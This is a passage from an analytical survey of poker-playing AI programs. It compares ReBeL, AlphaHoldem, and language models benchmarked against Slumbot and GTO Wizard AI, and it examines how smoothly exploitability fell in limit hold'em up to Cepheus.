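Suppose the first player in Kuhn's game bets every king, a third of the jacks and no queens. After a bet, the public belief about that player's card is 75% king and 25% jack. If the player never bluffed, the same bet would lead to a different belief state, 100% king, with the same chips on the table.

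One way to picture this is that a referee holds all the private cards. Each player announces what they would do with every possible hand, and the referee carries out the plan for the player's actual hand. Everything the players know is now public, as in chess. But a "move" is a plan for up to 1,326 hands, so ReBeL uses CFR to find it.

During training, ReBeL starts from a belief state and solves the next part of the hand, using a network to estimate values where the search stops. The solution gives a better estimate of the starting state's value, which becomes a training example for the network. ReBeL then moves to a belief state at the edge of the search and repeats the process until the hand ends. DeepStack's networks learned from randomly generated situations, whereas ReBeL's learned from situations that came up in its own play.

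Wizwand's *Heads-up No-Limit Hold'em Poker on Slumbot benchmark agent*, an online collection of results, lists ReBeL's win over Slumbot as 45 ± 10 mbb/g. ReBeL also beat Baby Tartanian8 by 9 mbb/g, with a margin of error of about 8. It beat Dong Kim, who had lost the least to Libratus, by 165 mbb/g over 7,500 hands, with a margin of about 135. The win over Kim is statistically significant, but he was only one opponent and the margin is too wide to show whether ReBeL was stronger than Libratus.

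ReBeL did not group hands, but its developers used their knowledge of typical bet sizes to limit it to at most nine actions per decision. When an opponent made a bet that was not among those actions, ReBeL added it to the search. The same algorithm learned Liar's Dice, a bluffing game with hidden dice.

### Student of Games

Student of Games, first described in 2021 and published in a journal in 2023, used one algorithm to play chess, Go, no-limit hold'em and Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives chase a player who usually moves unseen. Several of its developers had worked on DeepStack. In chess and Go, nothing is hidden, so the belief state is the position on the board.

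The search starts with a small tree and alternates between improving the strategy with CFR and adding promising new positions. It can therefore look far ahead along a few lines, which is important in chess, while still handling hidden cards.

Student of Games beat Slumbot by only 7 mbb/g, with a published uncertainty of 3. It also beat the strongest existing program at Scotland Yard. At chess and Go it played well, but AlphaZero, designed for games without hidden information, was much stronger. Playing a wider range of games seems to have made Student of Games somewhat weaker at each. In poker, the program still considered only a few bet sizes.

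### AlphaHoldem

In AlphaHoldem, which Chinese researchers introduced in 2022, a single network takes the cards and betting history and returns a probability for each action in about three milliseconds. The program uses neither CFR nor search during play. It learned by reinforcement learning, playing against its best earlier versions and making successful actions more likely.

It is listed as beating Slumbot by 112 ± 16 mbb/g over 100,000 hands. Uncorrected results from that many no-limit hands would have a margin of error of at least 80 mbb/g, so the figure presumably includes a correction for luck.

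On that evidence, a program can beat Slumbot without searching during play. But Brown and colleagues point out that most popular reinforcement learning algorithms don't reach an equilibrium in games with hidden information. AlphaHoldem could therefore have serious weaknesses that Slumbot, which doesn't adapt, would never find.

### Slumbot as a common opponent

Slumbot became the usual test for these programs mainly because it was available to other researchers, while Libratus and Pluribus were private. The table shows results against Slumbot in mbb/g, with 95% margins of error unless marked otherwise.

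| Program | Year | Search during play | Result against Slumbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supremus | 2020 | yes | +176 ± 86 |
| ReBeL | 2020 | yes | +45 ± 10 |
| Student of Games | 2021 | yes | +7 ± 3 (as published) |
| AlphaHoldem | 2022 | no | +112 ± 16 |
| GTO Wizard AI | 2022 | yes | +194 ± 80 (if the published 41 is a standard error) |

This ranking is unreliable because each score depends on how well a program exploits Slumbot's particular mistakes. Worst-case tests have shown that versions of Slumbot can lose more than 1,000 mbb/g, so a program that happened to exploit a few of its weaknesses could score higher than one closer to equilibrium.

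The opponent, Slumbot, also changed over time. Wizwand lists a win of 36 ± 12 mbb/g for Baby Tartanian8, which had beaten Slumbot by no more than 24 in the 2016 competition. The margins of error aren't always comparable either. In September 2025, PokerGPT, a language model with extra training on poker, had the list's highest score, 158 ± 49 over 10,000 hands. SpinGPT, another such model, scored 134 ± 129 over 30,000. More hands should have given SpinGPT a smaller margin, so the two results probably didn't use the same luck correction.

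### Language models against an equilibrium program

Ordinary language models have no special poker training, although their training text includes a great deal about the game. Early tests often used fixed questions, such as the 11,000 situations in *PokerBench* (2025). A good answer to a single question doesn't show that a model can play a whole hand, or mix its actions well over thousands of hands.

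In March 2026, *GTO Wizard Benchmark* reported results for models that each played 5,000 hands against GTO Wizard AI, with AIVAT used to correct for luck. The models received a text description of each situation and had no calculators or other tools. GTO Wizard sells poker training built around GTO Wizard AI, so it has an interest in the outcome, but other researchers can use the same test. *PokerSkill* used it in April and May 2026, with at least 5,000 hands per result. It tested newer models and gave some models detailed poker rules written by experts.

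The table combines both sets of results in mbb/g, with 95% margins of error calculated from the published standard errors.

| Player | Published | Without added rules | With added rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, extra high reasoning | May 2026 | −132 ± 49 | −57 ± 41 |
| GPT-5.3, extra high reasoning | March 2026 | −160 ± 60 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | May 2026 | −170 ± 55 | −87 ± 125 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high reasoning | March 2026 | −178 ± 73 | – |
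| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 (rules: May) | −204 ± 86 | −80 ± 57 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | March 2026 | −308 ± 45 | – |
| Kimi K2.5 | March 2026 | −414 ± 124 | – |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | March 2026 | −575 ± 135 | – |
| Grok 4, high reasoning | March 2026 | −600 ± 151 | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2026 | −1,362 ± 256 | – |
| Rules without a language model | May 2026 | – | −132 ± 37 |
| Always fold | March 2026 | −646 ± 34 | – |

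(Always folding loses less than 750 here because GTO Wizard AI sometimes folds first.)

Every model lost by AIVAT's estimate, which corrects for luck, and the best ones were too close together to rank. GPT-5.4 lost more than three times as much when it had no time to reason. Without the luck correction, GPT-5.4 with extra high reasoning and Claude Opus 4.6 would have appeared to win, since they finished 291 and 209 mbb/g ahead in chips.

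Without added rules, the strongest models lost about as much to GTO Wizard AI as Slumbot had in 2022. They might not break even against Slumbot, though, because results against a third player don't determine how a direct match would go, and GTO Wizard AI may have improved since 2022.

### Typical errors

Some mistakes are basic misreadings of the cards. GPT-5.3 got the suits of its private cards wrong in about 2% of hands, usually by treating two cards of different suits as suited. GPT-4 once counted five fives for each player when the public cards included three. *PokerSkill* describes a hand in which Claude Opus 4.6 held a four and the public cards included two more, but it misread its hand as a king and a queen with no pair.

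GPT-5.3 makes other mistakes because it plans one hand at a time, which Pluribus's search avoids. As the big blind facing a raise, it re-raised only with its very best hands and called with almost everything else, so an observant opponent could fold to its re-raises.

GTO Wizard AI doesn't adapt to its opponents, so the benchmark only partly penalises this kind of predictability. Similarly, an equilibrium player of rock-paper-scissors only breaks even against someone who always plays rock. The scores may therefore greatly understate how exploitable language models are.

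### Adding expert rules

The rules in *PokerSkill* bring back much of the poker-specific design. Ordinary code classifies the hand, the public cards and the betting, then gives the model the relevant advice. The code uses about 60 betting patterns and 23 classes of hand, plus tables for play before the flop. Each hand also has a "budget" that limits how much the model can bet or call with it. The model usually chooses among the few actions that remain.

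The system runs no equilibrium solver during play, but the experts who wrote its rules had learned from solvers. The rules alone lost 132 mbb/g, the same as GPT-5.5 alone. GPT-5.5 with the rules lost 57 mbb/g, a statistically significant improvement on either alone. The two Claude models with the rules did not do significantly better than the rules alone, so it is unclear how much those models contributed. Even the best combination lost slightly more than a professional aims to win.

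### Language models against each other

A tournament between language models shows which one did best against the others, but all of them may play badly. In October 2025, nine models played no-limit hold'em for five days on PokerBattle.ai. OpenAI's o3 won, and the models struggled with bluffing, position and basic arithmetic, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament*.

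SweetSoftPillow's *AI Poker Tournament Results* reports winnings over 3,799 hands of $36,691 for o3, $33,641 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and $28,796 for Grok. At the $10/$20 blinds reported in tbreak's *openai o3 wins ai poker tournament*, these are win rates of 483, 443 and 379 mbb/g. If these results varied as much as Pluribus's uncorrected results, each win rate has a margin of error of around 280 mbb/g, so the order of the top three could easily be luck.

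A larger lead can be a poor measure of a program's quality. *LLM Poker Arena* (Ohanian, 2026) reports 1,000-hand matches between six models, played in January 2026. GPT-5.2 came first with 1,433 mbb/g, so its opponents lost almost twice as much as they would have by folding every hand.

From 2 to 4 February 2026, Google DeepMind and the data science site Kaggle held a heads-up no-limit tournament for the top eight models on their poker leaderboard. Kelly (2026) announced it in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* on the first day, before there was a winner. No single model dominated in another test, Vals AI's *Poker Agent*.

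Other contests test more than a model's own play. In *Husky Hold'em Benchmark*, by Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues, the models wrote poker programs that then played each other at six-player tables. Claude 4 Sonnet's program did best. The June 2026 tournament run by dev.fun let teams give their agents extra tools, including poker solvers, so a win there could be due more to the solver than to the language model.

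## How smooth the gains were

Limit hold'em has the better record of how steadily poker programs improved. Bowling and colleagues calculated the exploitability of programs that their group had built between 2003 and 2014, and played each one against Cepheus, their near-perfect strategy. Scores against Slumbot and in tournaments can't show how steady the gains were, because the opponents and conditions kept changing.

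| Program | Year | Exploitability (mbb/g) | Loss to Cepheus (mbb/g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 2003 | not calculated | 74.9 ± 23.7 |
| Hyperborean 2007 | 2007 | 298 | 27.4 ± 2.9 |
| Polaris 2007 | 2007 | 276 | 26.2 ± 3.0 |
| Hyperborean 2008 | 2008 | 267 | 22.5 ± 2.7 |
| Polaris 2008 | 2008 | 235 | 22.2 ± 2.6 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 2009 | 441 | 18.9 ± 2.6 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 2010 | 135 | 10.8 ± 2.5 |
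| Hyperborean 2011 | 2011 | 106 | 8.0 ± 2.4 |
| CFR-BR | 2012 | 37 | 9.2 ± 2.6 |
| Cepheus | 2014 | 0.986 | 0 |

(PsOpti4 takes too long over each action for the exploitability calculation.)

Exploitability nearly doubled in 2009, then fell by more than two thirds in a year. Losses to Cepheus fell much more evenly. One bad weakness is enough to raise exploitability, because a best response targets it. Cepheus plays a near-perfect strategy that doesn't target weaknesses, so it wins only what its opponent gives away against that strategy. The 2009 program lost 19 mbb/g to Cepheus and would have lost 441 to a best response.

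The gains look smooth partly because the numbers are small. From 2011 to 2012, exploitability fell by almost two thirds, but the loss to Cepheus rose from 8.0 to 9.2, a difference well within the margin of error. Any strategy breaks even against itself, so the final zero, for Cepheus against Cepheus, isn't a measurement.

These gains were too small to detect in matches of ordinary length. Bowling and colleagues had Cepheus play two million hands against most of the programs. They calculate that 100,000 hands without the duplicate format would leave a margin of error of 31 mbb/g, which is larger than Cepheus's advantage over any program in the table except PsOpti4.

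Official match results made progress look more sudden than it was. Polaris lost to professionals in 2007 and beat them in 2008, but its loss to Cepheus fell by only 4 mbb/g between the two versions.

### The setback of 2009

The 2009 program used strategy grafting, a way to solve a larger abstraction in pieces when the whole doesn't fit into memory. Waugh, Bard and Bowling (2009), in *Strategy Grafting in Extensive Games*, describe the method, which works as follows:

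1. Solve an abstraction that does fit. Its solution is the base strategy.
2. Divide the player's decisions into separate parts, such as one for each private card in Leduc hold'em.
3. For each part, set up a game in which the player can choose freely only within that part, using a finer grouping of cards, and has to follow the base strategy everywhere else. The opponent can choose freely throughout.
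4. Solve each of these games and keep only the player's strategy for the part in question. This piece is called a graft.
5. Join the grafts into one strategy.

In a Leduc tournament, all six grafted strategies beat the base strategies they came from, and five of them finished above all three base strategies. Alberta entered a grafted strategy in that year's limit hold'em competition.

Each graft may fit the base strategy but not the other grafts. Kuhn's three-card game is small enough to show how this can go wrong. Suppose the second player's base strategy always bets or calls with the king, never bluffs with the jack, and calls a bet with the queen one time in three. This strategy loses 1/18 of a chip per hand to a best response.

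A graft for the jack, solved while the king always bets, bluffs one time in three. A graft for the king is solved while the jack never bluffs. The opponent in that game folds to every bet, so betting the king earns no more than checking it, and the solver may return a strategy that always checks the king. Either graft is harmless on its own, but a player with both grafts bets after a check only when it holds a jack. The opponent can then call every such bet with the queen, which doubles the loss to 1/9 of a chip per hand.

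Waugh and colleagues proved that grafting can't do much harm against an opponent who plays a near-best response to the base strategy. In the example, that opponent folds the queen and never punishes the new bluffs. The proof doesn't cover an opponent who responds to the joined strategy. Waugh and colleagues acknowledged that, for limit hold'em, the guarantee also requires either knowing how the opponent groups hands or solving a game in which the opponent doesn't group them.

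The finer card grouping seems to have helped in ordinary play. Bowling and colleagues say that the 2009 program did better against Cepheus than its predecessors, although the improvement of 3.6 mbb/g over Hyperborean 2008 is about as large as its margin of error. The grouping also made the program's worst case worse, but researchers couldn't see this until they could calculate exploitability two years later. Even then it was easy to miss, because Johanson's chart of Alberta's programs from 2007 to 2010, which he and his colleagues described as showing a consistent decrease in exploitability, omits the 2009 program.

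### Was Cepheus a jump?

From 2012 to 2014, exploitability fell 38-fold, much faster than before. *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, by the research organisation AI Impacts, describes a way to measure how unusual such a step is. The method estimates how many years the earlier trend would have needed to produce the same progress, then subtracts the years that actually passed. A result above ten years counts as a substantial discontinuity, or jump.

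From 2007 to 2012, exploitability fell from 298 to 37 mbb/g, or about 1.5-fold a year. Cepheus then cut it 38-fold in two years, which would have taken 8.7 years at the earlier rate. That put Cepheus 6.7 years ahead of the trend, which is fast but not a jump by this standard.

The answer changes with the data and the scale. All the rows below use the same final value of 0.986.

| Choice of data and scale | Earlier rate per year | Worth of the last step | Ahead of trend |
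|---|---|---|---|
| Ratios, 2007 to 2012 | 1.5-fold | 8.7 years | 6.7 years |
| Ratios, with 26.6 mbb/g for 2012 | 1.6-fold | 6.8 years | 4.8 years |
| Ratios, without any 2012 program | 1.3-fold | 18.1 years | 15.1 years |
| Ratios, 2010 to 2012 only | 1.9-fold | 5.6 years | 3.6 years |
| Plain mbb/g, 2007 to 2012 | 52 mbb/g | 0.7 years | −1.3 years |

AI Impacts uses the best known result at each date. The second row follows this method most closely, because Alberta's largest CFR-BR strategy reached 26.6 mbb/g in 2012. But if nobody had developed CFR-BR, the same final program would have counted as a jump of 15 years.

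Measured in mbb/g, the last step was slower than the trend, and it had to be, because exploitability can't fall below zero. Even a perfect strategy would have gained only 37 mbb/g, which is also 0.7 years of progress at the earlier rate. A ratio scale has the opposite problem, because it would put a perfect strategy infinitely far ahead of any trend.

The size of the last step also depends on when the researchers stopped the computation, which was just after they reached their target. If they had let it run until exploitability reached 0.25 mbb/g that same year, the first row would have crossed the ten-year line, even though no poker player could have noticed the difference.

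The last step looks far larger on a third scale, the average number of hands a perfect opponent needed to win one big blind. That number was 3.4 against the 2007 program, 27 in 2012 and 1,014 against Cepheus. It rose by 4.7 hands a year from 2007 to 2012, so the step to Cepheus equalled 209 years of progress at that rate. AI Impacts would probably not accept that figure, because it treats a curve that steepens like this as exponential, which means comparing ratios again. Ratios seem the most sensible of these scales when losses per hand fell 300-fold in seven years, but that is a judgement the data can't confirm or refute.

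AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) covers 38 trends that its researchers chose because they seemed likely to contain jumps, and 20 of them did. The researchers found none in the ratings of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018. They also found none in image recognition errors when the neural network AlexNet appeared in 2012, whether they used the error rate, its logarithm or its inverse. Poker wasn't among the cases. It resembles chess on most of the choices above, but the chess record covers 34 years, while limit poker has only a handful of values over seven years, so a departure from its trend is less surprising.

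### The size of solved games

The size of the largest poker game that researchers could solve grew more steadily. These figures count information sets after merging equivalent suits.

| Year | Game | Information sets |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Rhode Island hold'em | 3.94 × 10⁶ |
| 2012 | Eric Jackson's abstraction of limit hold'em | 3.8 × 10¹⁰ |
| 2014 | Limit hold'em | 1.38 × 10¹³ |

From 2005 to 2012, the size of the largest imperfect-information game solved grew about 3.7-fold a year. The final step, to limit hold'em, was a factor of 363, which Bowling and colleagues round up to three orders of magnitude. At the earlier rate, that step would have taken 4.5 years. It took two, so limit hold'em was solved 2.5 years ahead of the trend.

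This result is less sensitive to the choice of end points. It hardly changes when the starting point is the largest game in the 2007 CFR paper, which has 57 million information sets. Replacing Jackson's game with Hyperborean's 2011 abstraction, which has 5.8 billion information sets, makes the last step worth 6.4 years, and that step took three years. Counting information sets the same way for every game matters more. Limit hold'em has 3.19 × 10¹⁴ information sets before the merging, and comparing that number with Jackson's would raise the last step from 4.5 years to almost seven.

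Game size doesn't measure how accurately researchers solved each game, and it stopped being a useful measure of playing strength after 2014. Johanson calculated that storing a strategy for the competition's no-limit game, at one byte per action, would take 5 × 10¹³⁵ yottabytes, where a yottabyte is a trillion terabytes. Even if the size of solved games grew 3.7-fold a year, researchers would need more than 250 years to get from limit to no-limit. Yet programs beat no-limit specialists in 2017 without solving the game.

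### From Claudico to Libratus

No series of exact exploitability values exists for no-limit hold'em, so the clearest sign of progress is the change in results between Carnegie Mellon's two matches. Claudico lost by 92 mbb/g in 2015, with a margin of error of around 100. Libratus won by 147 in 2017, with a margin of about 80. The difference is 239 mbb/g, with a margin of roughly 130, so luck is unlikely to explain it.

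But Claudico and Libratus faced different groups of players. Only Dong Kim and Jason Les played both. Bjorn Li and Doug Polk, who won the most from Claudico, didn't play Libratus.

| Player | Against Claudico (mbb/g) | Against Libratus (mbb/g) |
|---|---|---|
| Dong Kim | +35 | −29 |
| Jason Les | −40 | −293 |
| Average of the two | −3 | −161 |

The two players' average result worsened by 158 mbb/g between the matches. If the hands varied as much as in the full matches, the margin of error is about 180 mbb/g, so their results alone aren't enough to conclude that Libratus was stronger. The players may also have improved between the matches, which would hide some of the program's progress. Libratus was almost certainly the better program, given its tests against Baby Tartanian8, but the size of the improvement is very uncertain.

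Two matches are also too few to show whether progress was smooth. AI Impacts requires at least two earlier points before it calls a third one a jump. Here the only earlier point comes from a match against a different group of opponents.

Local best response gives a rough record of how the worst-case losses of no-limit programs changed. When it waited until the turn to bet and had 56 bet sizes, it won 5,062 mbb/g from Alberta's 2013 program, 4,675 from the 2014 version and 3,302 from Act1 in 2016. Then it lost to DeepStack in every setting the DeepStack team tried. Its winnings had been falling by about 590 mbb/g a year. At that rate they would have taken five to six more years to reach zero, and they took about one. This is the sharpest change in the no-limit record, but the test settings differed, and the results are only lower bounds on worst-case losses, so they can't show how large the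 real improvement was.

### Algorithms, computing and measurement

Johanson credits both better algorithms and more powerful hardware for the growth in solved games. Leduc hold'em is an example of what the algorithms contributed on their own. It is easy to solve today on trivial hardware, but he writes that it would be intractable even on a modern computer with the methods known to von Neumann, the founder of game theory.

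The cleanest comparison in limit hold'em is between Hyperborean 2011 and the 2012 CFR-BR program, because both used the same abstraction but different algorithms. On a logarithmic scale, the change of algorithm accounts for a little under a fifth of the total fall in exploitability from 2007 to 2014.

The last step is harder to divide between better algorithms and more computing power. Cepheus's 200 computers had 200 terabytes of disk in total, too little for the 262 terabytes that ordinary CFR needed. Compression and CFR+ made the calculation possible on those machines, but it still took 900 core-years.

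A comparison with 2007 gives a rough idea of how much progress came from more computing and how much from better algorithms. The largest game in the original CFR paper took about 1,300 processor-hours to solve, and Cepheus took 7.9 million core-hours. Computing grew about 6,000-fold while the number of information sets grew 240,000-fold, so processor time per information set fell about 40-fold. Better algorithms can't account for all of that drop, because processors also became faster and the 2007 game had about 30 times as many states per information set, which increased its processor time per set.

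More computing didn't always go with later or stronger programs.

| Program | Core-hours for the stored strategy | Computing during play |
|---|---|---|
| Cepheus | 7.9 million | looks up its stored strategy |
| Libratus | 6 million | 50 computers per game |
| Pluribus | 12,400 | two processors |

Pluribus used about 1/640 as many core-hours as Cepheus, even though it played a much larger game. But it could use search and didn't have to be almost unbeatable.

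The difference in computing is a more serious problem for the comparison between Claudico and Libratus. Claudico's 961 cores would have used about two million core-hours in three months, and Libratus's blueprint took about three times as much. Search probably mattered more, since the blueprint alone did no better than Baby Tartanian8 in Brown and Sandholm's test. But nested solving also took millions of core-hours, so that test doesn't separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the hardware either.

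Measurement is the third cause, and its effect is the hardest to estimate. Exploitability fell about 1.3-fold a year from 2007 to 2011, when researchers mostly worked without the exact calculation, and almost fivefold a year from 2011 to 2014. Seeing mistakes such as the one in 2009 must have helped. But the calculation was also partly an algorithmic advance. Johanson writes that two later solvers, CFR-BR and CFR+, reused its way of handling all private hands together, so its effect can't be separated from theirs.

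### What people expected

Koller and Pfeffer doubted in 1997 that anyone would ever solve full-scale poker. Researchers solved limit hold'em 17 years later, but the doubt still looks reasonable for no-limit, if solving it means finding an equilibrium for the whole game.

Alberta's researchers were also too pessimistic, even a few years before Cepheus essentially solved limit hold'em. In a 2012 paper that Johanson included in his thesis, they called computing an equilibrium for the game intractable for all known algorithms, and estimated that CFR would need hundreds of processor-years and more than ten petabytes of memory. The time estimate was about right, but the memory estimate was roughly a thousand times what Cepheus needed.

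Extrapolating the trends in 2012 would have given a better forecast. The growth in solved games implied that limit hold'em would be solved in about 2016, and the decline in the table implied that exploitability would reach 1 mbb/g in about 2020. Both dates were too late, but neither trend suggested that the goal was out of reach.

In a 2016 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, machine learning researchers estimated when a program would play well enough to win the World Series of Poker. The median answer was a 50% chance within about four years. Pluribus beat professionals three years after the survey, which is consistent with that estimate, but it never played a tournament like the main event, so the forecast can't be scored exactly.

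Bettors expected Libratus to lose. Darrow (2017) reported odds of 4 or 5 to 1 in favour of the humans, the same figures that Carnegie Mellon University and the poker magazine Card Player attributed to Sandholm. Ignoring the bookmakers' margin, those odds gave Libratus a 17% to 20% chance of winning. By the eighth day, people were betting on which of the four players would lose the least. The bettors had good reason to doubt Libratus, because the laboratory's previous program had lost 20 months earlier. Libratus's win in a single match doesn't prove the odds wrong, because a win at those odds isn't rare enough.
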